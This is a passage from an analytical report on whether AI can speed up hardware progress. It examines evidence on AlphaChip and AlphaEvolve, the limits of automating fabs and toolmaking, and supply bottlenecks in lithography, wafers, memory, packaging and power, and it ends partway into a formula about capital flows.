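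A high r is a real advantage here, because the chip technology loop could still accelerate even if most of its additional researchers added nothing. But p may also be lower for chips. A software team can run thousands of small tests in an afternoon, whereas a chip team has to wait for a factory to make its test chips, and extra researchers do not make the factory faster. Nobody has measured p for either field, so it is unclear which loop the ceiling is more likely to constrain.

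Chip production can grow without new ideas, by building more copies of factories that already work. The ceiling on research therefore doesn't limit it, but the time needed to build each factory does.

### Could AI shorten the hardware delays?

AI can remove only the delays that come from thinking. Suppose a two-year cycle of the chip technology loop consists of nine months of design and fifteen months of manufacturing, installation and testing. If AI made the design work instantaneous, the cycle would still take fifteen months. To shorten it to three months, the length of a software cycle, AI would also have to make the physical steps five times faster.

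Forethought suggests that developers who wanted quick gains would start with chip designs that existing factories can print without new equipment. It adds that AI could also invent faster ways to build factories, and that automating the final assembly of a factory would bring results sooner than automating the machines that make its machines. These steps would shorten some cycles considerably, but the easiest ones leave the slow equipment unchanged.

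Forethought uses fruit flies to estimate how short the delays could eventually become. A fruit fly population can double in days, and each new fly has a brain, which is a computing device. If factories could double the stock of computing hardware that quickly, effective compute might double every day or so, about 100 times faster than today. But a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software, and nobody knows whether a machine could build general-purpose chips as quickly. The comparison is a reason not to treat today's construction times as fixed, but it does not help much with forecasting the next decade.

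How soon the hardware delays shrink may depend on the software loop. In Forethought's rapid scenario, software improves by at least six orders of magnitude within months, and the resulting AI is good enough to shorten the hardware delays significantly. The chip technology and chip production loops then start fast, before the software gains run out. Without those gains, the hardware loops would start slowly.

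The hardware loop would therefore be fastest when the software loop had already worked well. If the software loop turned out to be weak, AI progress would depend much more on hardware, but the AI available to speed up the factories would also be less capable.

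## Whether AI is already improving chips and chip factories

The estimates for the hardware loop assume that AI can do chip research and, for the production channel, build and run factories. So far AI has taken on some of the design work and much less of the physical work. Design suits AI because engineers already do it on computers and can check many results without making anything.

### What AI does at each stage

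| Stage | What AI does now | What still limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture (deciding what the chip contains) | Tests design rules, such as which data to keep in fast memory | Designers have to guess what AI models will need years later |
| Circuit design and checking | Writes and simplifies circuit code, writes tests | One missed error can ruin a production run |
| Layout | Places components, tunes the layout software | Full evaluation of a layout is slow |
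| Process development | Suggests settings for the next test | Test wafers take time to make and measure |
| Lithography | Speeds up simulations of how patterns print | New light sources, mirrors and materials need physical trials |
| Factory operation | Spots defects, predicts when machines will fail | People still repair machines and trace unfamiliar faults |
| Equipment making | Helps with design and diagnosis | Technicians assemble very precise machines in small numbers |

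When an AI system rewrites a circuit, it can often check within hours whether the new version works, but process development is slower. To improve an etching step, engineers choose a mixture of gases, a temperature, a pressure and a duration, then run a test wafer and measure the result. A modern chip goes through hundreds of steps, and a change that improves one can spoil another much later. AI can choose better tests so that engineers need fewer wafers, but each wafer still takes as long to make. AI also has little data to train on, because chipmakers keep their recipes secret and much of what experienced engineers know is not written down.

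### AlphaChip

The best-known case of AI in chip design is AlphaChip, a Google system for macro placement. Macros are a chip's large components, such as blocks of memory, and their positions affect how much wire the chip needs, how fast signals arrive and how much power it uses.

Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* compares arranging a chip's components to playing a game. AlphaChip starts with an empty grid, places one component at a time and receives a reward for the quality of the finished layout. Wiring up every attempt would take too long, so the reward uses a quick estimate based on wire length, density and congestion. AlphaChip first practises on parts of older chips, a step Google calls pre-training. According to Google DeepMind, it then takes hours to produce layouts that would take people weeks or months, and its layouts match or beat theirs. Google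 has used AlphaChip's layouts in several generations of its own AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), and the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek has built on the method.

Google published its AlphaChip method in *Nature* in 2021, and other researchers soon questioned whether it improved on existing software. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) compared it with human layouts, a commercial tool and simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that makes random changes and gradually becomes stricter about which ones it keeps. AlphaChip did not perform best in the first round of tests.

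Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, replied for Google that the test had not run their method properly because it skipped pre-training, used a twentieth as many processes to collect experience and half as many GPUs, and stopped training too early. They also objected that it used older manufacturing technologies. The objection about pre-training was serious because learning from earlier chips was supposed to be AlphaChip's main advantage.

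Cheng and colleagues then repeated the work with a version that Google had pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks and released in August 2024. They doubled the recommended amount of training, used about ten times as many data-collection processes as before, and added 7-nanometre designs. On Google's public test design, they scored slightly better than Google's reference run, which suggests they ran the system correctly.

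The table gives their results for BlackParrot, a four-core processor, in a 45-nanometre process. The timing shortfall is the total amount by which signals arrive late across the chip. Lower is better in every column. Computing time counts one GPU as ten CPUs.

| Method | Wire length | Timing shortfall | Power | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip without pre-training | 47.8 m | 1,203 ns | 4.82 W | 19,068 CPU-hours |
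| AlphaChip with Google's pre-training | 33.2 m | 1,487 ns | 4.57 W | 21,507 CPU-hours |
| Simulated annealing | 28.9 m | 3,013 ns | 4.51 W | 896 CPU-hours |
| Commercial tool | 23.1 m | 356 ns | 4.43 W | 2.6 CPU-hours |
| Human experts | 25.9 m | 322 ns | 4.47 W | not applicable |

Pre-training shortened the wiring by 31%, so Google was right that leaving it out put AlphaChip at a disadvantage. But the pre-trained version still did worse than the commercial tool on every measure here and used about 8,000 times as much computing.

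The results were similar across three designs in three manufacturing technologies. The commercial tool produced the shortest final wiring in eight of nine cases, and annealing got the best score on AlphaChip's own quick estimate in six. Human experts did better than the pre-trained AlphaChip in five of the six larger cases. But AlphaChip had a smaller timing shortfall than annealing in more than half of the cases.

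Goldie and colleagues also objected that the commercial tool came out years after AlphaChip and might have copied it. Cheng and colleagues tested a 2019 version of the tool, which predates Google's first AlphaChip paper. On a 7-nanometre design, that version produced wiring 13% shorter than AlphaChip's, though with somewhat worse timing. The tool's advantage in wire length therefore did not come from copying.

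### What Google's own use of AlphaChip adds

Google has evidence that outsiders can't check. Goldie and colleagues report a blind internal study from May 2020 in which AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool by 13 layouts to 4, with 3 ties, and another by 15 to 1, with 4 ties. They say the vendors' licences forbid them to publish the comparison. They also argue that Google would not put inferior layouts into a multibillion-dollar chip programme to defend a research paper, and say that its TPU engineers took a long time to trust the system.

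Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, asked Google for benchmark results and did not get them. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told the magazine that the research community had been unable to verify Google's claims but could not say they were wrong either. *Nature* investigated the original paper and in 2024 published an addendum instead of a correction. Both sides have a stake in the outcome. Andrew Kahng, a senior member of the group that tested AlphaChip, had also led work on a rival placement method.

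Both sets of results could be true, because Google's engineers train AlphaChip on confidential TPU designs and use it on similar ones, where that training should help most. So far, the public tests indicate that AlphaChip is not a general advance in chip design, and they are better evidence on that question because Cheng and colleagues released their data and scripts.

For the hardware loop, the size of the possible gain matters more than who wins the dispute. The commercial tool's layout of BlackParrot used 30% less wire than AlphaChip's but only 3% less power. On a smaller 7-nanometre design, all the methods were within about 1% of each other on power. Even in the results Google published in 2021, AlphaChip's layouts used between 12% less and about 2% more power than the human layouts. Placement also affects speed and area, but better placement alone is unlikely to double a chip's performance,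 and the hardware loop requires many doublings.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, a more recent Google system, works on a wider range of problems. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the system builds on the best ones. It therefore needs a fast and reliable test for each problem.

One of those problems involved an arithmetic circuit that TPUs use to multiply matrices, the main operation in training and running AI models. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from the circuit, and that Google included the change in an upcoming TPU. Any such change must pass checks that the circuit still gives correct answers. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the next TPUs, and reported that it took two days to find better rules for managing fast memory, work that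 had previously taken people months.

These are company claims, and the 2026 announcement gave no figures for how much faster, smaller or cheaper AlphaEvolve had made a TPU. But they are better evidence for the chip technology channel than AlphaChip, because the same method can work on many parts of a design. Saving months on each of fifty small problems with AI could add up to a large gain, even if no single result is impressive.

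Google has published more numbers for programs that run on existing chips. AlphaEvolve sped up an important program for training Google's Gemini models by 23% on average, which cut total training time by 1%. It also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve sped up two operations for computing on encrypted data by factors of 1.31 and 1.18 on a TPU v5e. Most of the larger gain came from splitting one block of data in two, which let the chip use its fastest storage better.

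These improvements belong to the software loop because they get more out of existing chips. They are also small compared with the growth in the world's stock of AI chips, which increases by 0.7% about every two days.

AlphaEvolve's lithography result is also a software improvement. According to Google DeepMind, the chipmaking start-up Substrate used AlphaEvolve to make its lithography simulations several times faster, which let it simulate larger areas of a chip. Engineers use these simulations to predict how light will distort a pattern and to correct for the distortion in advance. Faster simulation can reduce the number of physical trials, but it does not improve the light source or shorten the time a machine takes to print a wafer.

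### AI in commercial design tools

Few companies have the resources to build their own systems, as Google does. Most chip designers buy software from firms such as Synopsys and Cadence, which now sell AI features that adjust the software's many settings, write circuit code and generate tests. Newer products use AI agents to carry out several of these steps in a row.

It is hard to tell how much these products help. Vendors choose which results to publicise, and the licence terms that stopped Google from publishing its comparison also apply to other customers. Even an accurate claim that an agent makes engineers several times faster at writing tests may be weak evidence about the finished chip, because the engineers may spend the time saved waiting for something else.

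Thomas Andersen, who leads AI work at Synopsys, said in 2026 that attempts to use reinforcement learning to improve the core algorithms of design software had not really worked out. This fits the AlphaChip tests, in which conventional algorithms were hard to beat. It also suggests a different role for AI agents, which can operate the existing tools, interpret error messages and decide what to try next. People still do much of that work, so it has more left to automate than placement does.

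### Whether hardware progress has sped up

If AI were making chip research much faster, new chips should arrive sooner or improve more with each generation. Google's TPUs are the best place to look, since Google has used AI in their design the longest.

Goldie and colleagues report when each set of AlphaChip layouts reached tape-out, the point at which a company sends a finished design to the factory. Ten layouts went into the TPU v5e in August 2020, 15 into the v5p in September 2021 and 25 into Trillium in October 2022. The number of layouts more than doubled, but the gap between tape-outs stayed at 13 months, so the dates show no sign of a shorter design cycle. However, two intervals are very little data, and Google may have used any time it saved to improve the chips instead of finishing them sooner.

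The delays after tape-out also reduce the value of faster design. Trillium reached Google's cloud customers in 2024, about two years after that tape-out. Suppose a full turn takes two years and AI removes two months of layout work. If chips improve by the same proportion in each turn, the recent 49% annual growth in their performance per dollar would rise to about 55%. That would be a useful gain, but the price record for AI chips is too short and uneven for anyone to detect it. The lack of a visible acceleration is therefore only weak evidence that AI has not helped, though it does make a large effect unlikely, at least for chips on sale by the end of 2025.

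Most chips that engineers designed with the AI agents of 2026 have not reached customers yet. AI has become much better at coding since Google designed Trillium, and circuit design is largely a kind of coding, so AI's effect on hardware is probably larger now than it was in the past.

### What robots could add inside a fab

In the production channel, AI has less labour left to save because machines already do most of the repetitive work in a leading fab. People carry dust, which ruins chips, so wafers travel between machines in sealed containers on overhead tracks, and the machines load and process them automatically. The remaining staff mainly maintain equipment, investigate defects and adjust the process. These jobs are harder to automate than moving wafers.

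Equipment accounts for most of the cost of a leading fab. As an invented example, suppose that a batch of chips costs $100 to produce, of which $10 pays the fab's staff, $60 pays for equipment, and $30 pays for materials, energy and buildings. Of the $60 for equipment, $20 pays the toolmakers' workers, $20 pays their suppliers' workers, and the rest pays for materials and other costs. Automating only the fab staff's work would then save at most $10 per batch, while also automating the work of the toolmakers and their suppliers could save up to $50.

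| Whose labour becomes free | Cost of the batch | Chips per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | $100 | 1 |
| Factory staff | $90 | 1.11 times |
| Factory staff and toolmakers' workers | $70 | 1.43 times |
| Factory staff, toolmakers' and suppliers' workers | $50 | 2 times |

Replacing everyone in the factory gives a one-time gain of 11%, which the recent trend in chip performance per dollar matches in about three months. Most of the potential saving is at the toolmakers and their suppliers, so robots that can only run a fab are much less valuable than robots that can also make its equipment.

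Machine capacity is a problem as well as cost. A robot that maintains a lithography machine may reduce breakdowns, but it does not make the machine print more wafers per hour. Once a factory's machines run almost continuously, its owner can produce many more chips only by installing more machines or improving the existing ones.

### Robots for toolmaking and construction

Making chipmaking tools is difficult to automate because so few are built. ASML's most advanced machines are among the most complicated products anyone manufactures, and its technicians might perform a particular assembly step only a few dozen times a year before the design changes. A car factory, by contrast, can spread the cost of programming a robot over hundreds of thousands of identical cars. Automating a step at ASML makes sense only if teaching it to a robot costs little, perhaps because the robot can learn from a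 demonstration or a written manual.

The machines' parts come from specialised suppliers, some of which depend on skills that workers have developed over decades. Zeiss, for example, makes ASML's mirrors, whose surfaces have to be smooth almost to the width of an atom. Polishing and measuring are already heavily automated. Working out why a mirror has come out slightly wrong is harder, and some of the knowledge needed may not be written down.

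Automating fab construction would also require general-purpose robots. Crews must install clean rooms, pipes for dangerous gases, ultra-pure water systems and vibration-resistant floors, and then connect the production machines. Construction companies use robots for some repetitive jobs, such as drilling into ceilings or tying steel bars, but skilled workers do most of the installation. A building site changes every day, which makes it much harder for robots than a factory where each part arrives in the same position.

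The argument that twice as many robots could build twice as many robots therefore holds only if robots can do nearly all of this work, but AI could help before such robots exist. An inexperienced technician could use a system trained on thousands of equipment failures to find out which part to inspect and how to replace it. Toolmakers could then train staff faster and run more production lines, with people still doing the manual work. This would ease the shortage of experts but not remove the limit on the total number of workers, so it would speed up the production channel without making it self-sustaining.

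### Whether a small share would be enough

Defenders of the hardware loop can reply that growth could accelerate without AI running a fab or inventing a new lithography machine. Automating a fifth of hardware research would be enough, according to Davidson and colleagues' central figures. AI already helps with circuit code, testing and layout, which take up a lot of engineers' time.

But that fifth has to consist of work where more AI keeps producing more progress. Chip designers automated much of placement long before AlphaChip, and commercial tools now finish it in minutes. Running a placement tool a thousand times as long would probably improve the chip very little. If such tasks counted fully towards that fifth, ordinary software would have brought the industry close to it decades ago.

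A task's share also depends on how much it contributes to hardware progress. If chip design accounts for half of hardware research and layout for a tenth of design, fully automating layout would cover only 5% of hardware research. AI would also have to take over most circuit design and testing to reach 20% without automating any process development. Agents might do this within a few years, but public evidence does not show that they have.

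Chip companies could settle much of the question with experiments. They could give similar design tasks to teams with and without AI agents, then compare the working hours and the power, speed and area of the finished circuits. They could also double the agents' computing power and measure how much the designs improved. If the improvement were small, more AI labour would contribute little to the feedback loop, however many tasks the agents performed.

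The clearest industry-wide sign that AI is improving chips and chip factories would be a reversal of the long fall in research productivity. Chips would have to keep improving at the same rate while companies spent less on research, or improve faster without a matching rise in spending. Researchers would need to adjust for changes in profit margins and follow several generations of chips, since one good generation can skew the results over a short period.

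The most useful measure of AI's effect on process development would be how many test wafers and months a fab needs to bring a new process to a given yield (the share of chips that work). If fabs that used AI heavily halved both, AI would be speeding up research that depends on physical experiments. No chipmaker has published such a result.

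## Whether chip supply can grow fast enough

The world's stock of AI computing power has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, but no part of the chip industry plans to expand nearly that fast. Better chips make up some of the difference. The rest comes from shifting factory capacity to AI from phones, PCs and other products, and that capacity is limited.

Slow growth in chip supply weakens two channels of the hardware loop. In the capital channel, extra money raises prices instead of buying more chips, and the chip production channel starts from a low growth rate. Making AI chips requires every stage of the supply chain, so the scarcest stage limits total output. For example, a company with plenty of processors but too little memory can't build more AI servers.

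### Lithography machines

The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML makes, according to IBTimes Australia's *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026). ASML plans to make about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026, up from 44 in 2025. It intends to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027 and perhaps by another 30% in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). That would mean roughly 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028. ASML expects demand to exceed even this, and chipmakers are already placing orders for 2028.

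Chip output depends on all the machines in the world's fabs, including those delivered in earlier years. If chipmakers had 300 EUV machines at the start of 2026, ASML's plans would bring the total to 365 by the end of that year, 450 by the end of 2027 and 560 by the end of 2028. ASML's annual production would rise by 30% or more, but the number of machines in use would grow by only 22% to 24% a year.

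ASML can also make each machine faster. A model due in early 2027 will process up to 260 wafers an hour instead of 230, which is 21,600 more exposures a month if it runs nonstop. A modern wafer needs many EUV exposures, so if it needs 20, the faster machine could handle about 1,080 more wafers a month. ASML sells upgrades for older machines too, which add capacity much sooner than a new machine or a new building.

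### Wafer fabrication

The next stage depends almost as heavily on one company, TSMC. An analyst at the trading platform eToro said that every leading AI chip still goes through TSMC's factories (The Straits Times, *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter*, 2026).

In 2026, Nvidia, Google and Amazon all moved their main AI chips to TSMC's 3-nanometre process. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that AI takes just under 60% of that process's output in 2026 and will take 86% in 2027 (The Decoder, *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*, 2026). It also expected the 3-nanometre lines to run above 100% of their capacity in late 2026, which is possible because TSMC can do some of the steps in other fabs. These are an outside firm's estimates, but *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) also reported in September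 that TSMC was short of capacity for 3-nanometre and newer 2-nanometre chips.

TSMC has nearly 20 factories under construction, according to the transcript of its October investor call in 张's *台积电法说会* (2026). It expects to more than double its annual capacity for 2-nanometre chips in 2027. To make more 3-nanometre chips, it is also adding factories in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan and converting 5-nanometre equipment.

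A common rule of thumb is that a leading fab takes two to three years to build and one or two more to reach full output, but projects vary widely. In October 2026 TSMC announced another 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, where it already has several, and said volume production would start in the first half of 2028, at most about 20 months later. Its second Arizona fab, announced in December 2022, will start production in the third quarter of 2027, after nearly five years. Output also rises gradually after a fab opens. TSMC began volume production of 2-nanometre chips at the end of 2025, and they made up 3% of its sales in the second quarter of 2026 and 8% in the third, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

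Equipment may delay these projects more than construction does. A TSMC executive said at a trade fair that by July 2026 the company needed 1.9 times as many machines for 2026 as it had projected at the end of 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC fab equipment demand nearly doubles in six months* (2026). This figure measures what TSMC wants to buy, not what toolmakers can deliver, and nearly every other chipmaker is trying to buy the same kinds of machine.

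### High-bandwidth memory

An AI processor is useful only if data reach it quickly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) makes this possible by stacking several dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, beside the processor. SK hynix is one of three major memory makers, according to MarketWatch's *SK Hynix delivered on third-quarter results* (2026); the others are Samsung and Micron. SK hynix has almost half of the HBM market, according to Nomura figures in Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026).

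Memory is probably the tightest stage currently. SK hynix told investors in October that customers wanted more than twice as much HBM as it could supply (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). It also said that its DRAM and HBM were "effectively sold out" through 2029 (Korea JoongAng Daily, 2026, *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029*). But signed contracts cover only a little over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, and the rest of that claim depends on negotiations still under way.

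The three companies differ on how long the shortage will last. SK hynix (2026) expects it to continue through 2030. Samsung expects a tight market through 2028, according to Khaleej Times' *Samsung sees AI chip shortage worsening, keeps investors in suspense on returns* (2026). Micron expects supply to be even tighter in 2027 and 2028 than it is now, according to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026). All three benefit when customers fear a shortage, so their forecasts may overstate how long it will last. But customers are signing contracts that typically run for five years and include deposits, which suggests they largely believe the forecasts.

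New memory factories will do little to ease the shortage before 2028. SK hynix will have its newest plant, M15X, at full capacity by the end of 2026 and plans to have the first phase of its Yongin site fully operating in 2027. Micron is spending more on construction, but its chief executive said most of the extra money would provide factory space only in late 2028 and beyond, according to Asianet Newsable's *MU Stock Drops After Hours* (2026). Samsung doubts that the industry's additional spending in 2027 will raise output much in 2028, as 권 (2026) reported in *삼성전자 "메모리 공급난 2028년에도 지속"…HBM4E·HBM5도 변수*.

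HBM also uses a lot of factory capacity. SemiAnalysis estimates that it takes about three times as much wafer capacity as ordinary DRAM for the same amount of memory, and that the newest generation may take almost four times as much. Moving wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM therefore reduces total memory output. Samsung expects later generations to need larger dies and more layers of metal wiring, which would make the reduction larger. SK hynix expects the DRAM market as a whole to grow by around 25% in 2027.

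### Advanced packaging

Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory dies into one AI chip. TSMC's version, CoWoS, is the standard for Nvidia's data-centre chips. Taiwanese press reports put TSMC's capacity at 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 and 260,000 at the end of 2028, according to TecnoAndroid (2026). Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, relayed industry talk of at least 200,000 a month in 2027. TSMC was much less precise in October, when it publicly promised to work with customers to provide enough capacity.

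Packaging is easier to expand than wafer fabrication. Chen gives lead times of at least seven to nine months for packaging equipment, whereas chipmakers may wait years for EUV machines. Packaging also has more potential suppliers. Taiwanese analysts expect Intel's rival technology, EMIB-T, to provide the equivalent of 15,000 to 20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027 and 40,000 to 45,000 in 2028. Other packaging firms, including Amkor and ASE, are already getting orders that TSMC has no room for. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, acknowledged that rivals could compete on cost in some cases but said CoWoS was still customers' first choice, according to 聯合新聞網's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026).

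Doubling packaging capacity doesn't necessarily double the number of AI chips, because the packages are getting bigger. TSMC now makes packages with five times the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and it is developing versions with nine and fourteen times that area. The largest would use nearly three times as much packaging area as today's. Computing power per wafer is therefore a better measure than the number of chips.

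### Data centres and power

Finished chips need a building with electricity and cooling. Many companies can build one, usually in one to three years, though connecting it to the power grid can take longer. To avoid that wait, developers sometimes install their own gas turbines.

TSMC sends teams to check the progress of American data centres and their power supply, because it doesn't want to build fabs for chips that data centres can't power. In October it said the results were good and the large cloud companies were well prepared. SK hynix's finance chief expected those companies' capital spending to rise by more than 60% in 2027 and put growth in their secured power capacity at more than 100%. Both firms have an interest in being optimistic, and a company can secure power years before it is delivered.

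If computing power keeps growing at its present 3.3-fold a year and chips do 1.4 times as much computing per watt each year, AI's power supply has to grow roughly 2.4-fold a year. A doubling in 2027 would come fairly close to that. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimated that AI chips used between 0.1% and 0.3% of the world's electricity. But five years of 2.4-fold growth would multiply that use by more than 70, to between 7% and 22% of today's supply. Power may not be the tightest limit in 2027, but it becomes a severe one by the early 2030s if the other stages keep up.

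### From 1.4-fold to 3.3-fold

TSMC reportedly plans to double its packaging capacity in two years, or about 1.4-fold growth a year. Better chips also increase the computing power that each packaged wafer provides. The closest available measure of this improvement is Epoch AI's figure for performance per dollar, which rises 1.49-fold a year, although price changes affect it too.

The table adds up these sources of growth from the end of 2026 to the end of 2028. It uses the midpoint of Intel's 2028 range and counts Intel's 2026 capacity as zero.

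| Source of growth over two years | Multiplies output by | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC's packaging plan | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Intel's packaging | 1.16 | 2.3 |
| Better chips | 2.2 | 5.2 |
| Still missing for growth of 2.5-fold a year | 1.2 | 6.3 |
| Still missing for growth of 3.3-fold a year | 2.1 | 10.9 |

The plans support growth in computing power of about 2.3-fold a year. That is slightly below the 2.5-fold annual growth that Epoch AI finds in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, but well below 3.3-fold. To sustain 3.3-fold growth, the industry would have to raise its output to more than twice the level reportedly planned for the end of 2028, or chips would have to improve about 2.2-fold a year instead of 1.49-fold.

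Expanding packaging also requires more wafers, and for a while TSMC can supply them by making fewer phone chips. If AI's share of 3-nanometre output rises from 60% to 86%, AI gets 1.43 times as many of those wafers without any new fabs. Packaging capacity of 200,000 wafers a month in 2027 would be 1.54 times the capacity at the end of 2026. The shift from phone chips could therefore supply most of the wafers needed for that year's growth, and total 3-nanometre output would have to rise by only about 8%.

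The following year is harder. Packaging grows by another 30%, but even if AI took every remaining 3-nanometre wafer, its supply would rise by only 16%. New fabs have to provide the rest, and after that they have to provide all of it. (Some AI chips will move to the 2-nanometre process, which delays the problem, but phone makers want those wafers too.)

### Gains that can happen only once

Moving wafers from phones to AI chips is the clearest example of a gain that the industry can't repeat, because there are only so many phone wafers to move. SemiAnalysis calculates that a quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers now used for smartphones would make about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin chips. Samsung's phone and network business lost 0.6 trillion won in the third quarter of 2026 because of cost pressures, according to Mathur (2026), in *Samsung sees AI memory demand outstripping supply, raising cost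 concerns*. Higher memory prices reduce demand for phones, which frees wafers for AI.

Converting old production lines gives a one-time increase in the supply of newer chips. TSMC can convert a 5-nanometre machine to 3-nanometre production only once, and it then makes fewer 5-nanometre chips. Running a fab above its normal capacity also raises output once but doesn't sustain growth.

Customers are also stretching the supply of memory by using stacks with fewer layers. From 240 DRAM dies, for example, SK hynix could make 20 stacks with 12 layers or 30 stacks with 8, enough to equip 50% more chips. SK hynix described the change as a way for customers to build more AI systems from a limited supply. But each 8-layer stack holds a third less memory unless the dies become denser, and developers can't keep removing layers without slowing down the models that run on the chips.

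Chips have also become faster partly by using lower-precision numbers, and that source of improvement is running out. A processor can do roughly twice as many calculations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and twice as many again with 4-bit numbers, but there is little room to go below 4 bits. Developers have already used much of this gain, so the next doubling of speed will need more engineering than the last.

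More lithography machines, more factories and better chip designs can sustain growth for longer. If the number of EUV machines grows by about 25% a year and chips keep improving 1.49-fold a year, computing power grows about 1.9-fold a year. Once AI has taken all the capacity it can from other products, its computing power could grow at roughly this rate, doubling about every thirteen months instead of every seven.

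AI has been taking a larger share of an industry whose capacity doubles every two or three years, so recent growth makes the chip production channel look faster than it is. A self-sustaining production loop would have to speed up the expansion of the industry itself.

### War, export controls and local opposition

A war or blockade around Taiwan would do the most damage to chip supply. TSMC plans to build 13 factories in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six abroad. Its advanced fabs in Arizona offer only limited protection, because all of its advanced packaging is in Taiwan and it has to fly finished wafers there to be made into AI chips. The reported expansion plan would bring packaging to Arizona, but until that happens, losing access to Taiwan would stop most AI chip production in both places.

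Samsung and Intel couldn't replace TSMC quickly. Samsung expects to win more than twice as many 2-nanometre projects in 2026 as in 2025, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]*. It has also begun moving equipment into a new fab in Taylor, Texas, but it expects demand for its existing advanced lines to exceed their capacity. Customers would also have to redesign their chips for Samsung's process, which can take a year or more.

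An interruption at ASML would have a slower effect. Fabs could keep using the machines they have, at least until they ran short of spare parts, so chip production would continue but stop growing. But no other company could take over ASML's work. If a fire or an embargo halted production of EUV machines for two years, the about 195 machines planned for 2027 and 2028 would be delayed, and extra spending could do very little to speed them up.

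Export controls mostly change who gets chipmaking machines. They already prevent Chinese chipmakers from buying EUV machines and the more advanced models of the older DUV machines. China still provides about a fifth of ASML's revenue, and a bill in the US Congress, the MATCH Act, could reduce that share. Since ASML can't meet all the demand elsewhere, it could probably sell many of the affected machines to other customers. The world's supply of AI chips might hardly fall, while China's hardware loop would weaken. But China could retaliate by restricting materials that foreign chipmakers need, which could reduce the world's chip supply more than the controls would.

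Local opposition affects the last stage. At least 20 American data centre projects were reportedly cancelled in early 2026, but developers can send the same chips to other sites. Cancellations reduce the total number of chips installed only if suitable sites with power become scarce. They may still cause delays, which are costly because chips improve so quickly. After a chip has waited six months for electricity, a buyer can get about 22% more computing power for the same money.

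A pause on new grid connections would be worse than a series of separate cancellations, because it would stop many projects at once. If the grid operator in Texas, for example, refused new large customers for a year, developers would have to generate their own power or find it in other states, which have their own queues. Even so, a grid operator can end a pause by changing a rule, whereas a lost fab takes years to replace.

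### Why shortages may only delay growth

Defenders of the hardware loop can reply that high prices tend to end shortages by encouraging existing firms to expand and attracting new ones. Packaging is the best example so far, since demand that TSMC couldn't meet has given Intel, Amkor and ASE a chance to win business. Samsung is considering more fabs, and Terafab, a planned American factory linked to Elon Musk, may add capacity.

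This reply is convincing for packaging, where equipment takes months to arrive and several firms know how to use it. It is weaker for leading-edge wafers. TSMC is discussing whether it could use some of Terafab's capacity, but insists that it would have to run any such factory itself. The factory would then increase supply but would not add a new supplier. The reply is weakest for EUV machines, because ASML has no foreseeable rival, however much buyers are willing to pay.

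Defenders can also point out that installed chips usually keep running for several years. The table shows how the world's stock of chips would grow in different cases, assuming that it grew 3.3-fold during 2026 and that no chips are retired.

| New computing power delivered each year after 2026 | Growth of the stock in 2027 | Growth of the stock in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 3.3-fold a year | 3.30-fold | 3.30-fold |
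| Grows 2.3-fold a year (all the packaging plans and better chips) | 2.60-fold | 2.42-fold |
| Grows 1.4-fold a year (TSMC's packaging plan, no better chips) | 1.98-fold | 1.69-fold |
| Stays at the 2026 level | 1.70-fold | 1.41-fold |
| Stops | none | none |

If annual deliveries of computing power stayed at their 2026 level, the total stock would still grow by 70% in 2027. Only a near-total halt in deliveries, such as one caused by the loss of Taiwan's chip production, would stop growth.

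These figures describe how well the growth of computing power survives a shock, but the hardware loop also has to turn the money and skill that AI provides into additional chips. In the third quarter of 2026, SK hynix's revenue was about 4.3 times as high as a year earlier. If it sold 25% more memory, roughly the growth it expects for the DRAM market in 2027, then the remaining factor of about 3.4 came from higher prices and a more expensive mix of products. Hardwareluxx's *SK hynix weiter mit historischen Umsatz- und Gewinnrekorden* (2026) reports that SK hynix's DRAM prices rose by almost 30% in that quarter alone.

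Most of the extra money that AI companies spent on memory in 2026 therefore bought very little extra memory. It gave memory makers the profits to build more factories, but on Micron's schedule most of the new factory space will be ready in late 2028 or later.

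## Whether capital will keep flowing

The capital channel, in which better AI brings in money that buys more chips, is the only part of the hardware loop clearly operating today. Some forecasters agree but still expect growth in computing power to slow. They see an investment boom in which spending on chips is growing much faster than the economy, partly with money that investors could stop providing. Their case depends on how much revenue each improvement in AI brings in and how long investors will fund the remaining cost.

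### When revenue pays for the next model

Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition under which spending on compute and data would sustain acceleration even if algorithms contributed nothing:

$$\varepsilon_{Y,C} \times (\varepsilon_{C,T} + \varepsilon_{C,D}) > 1$$

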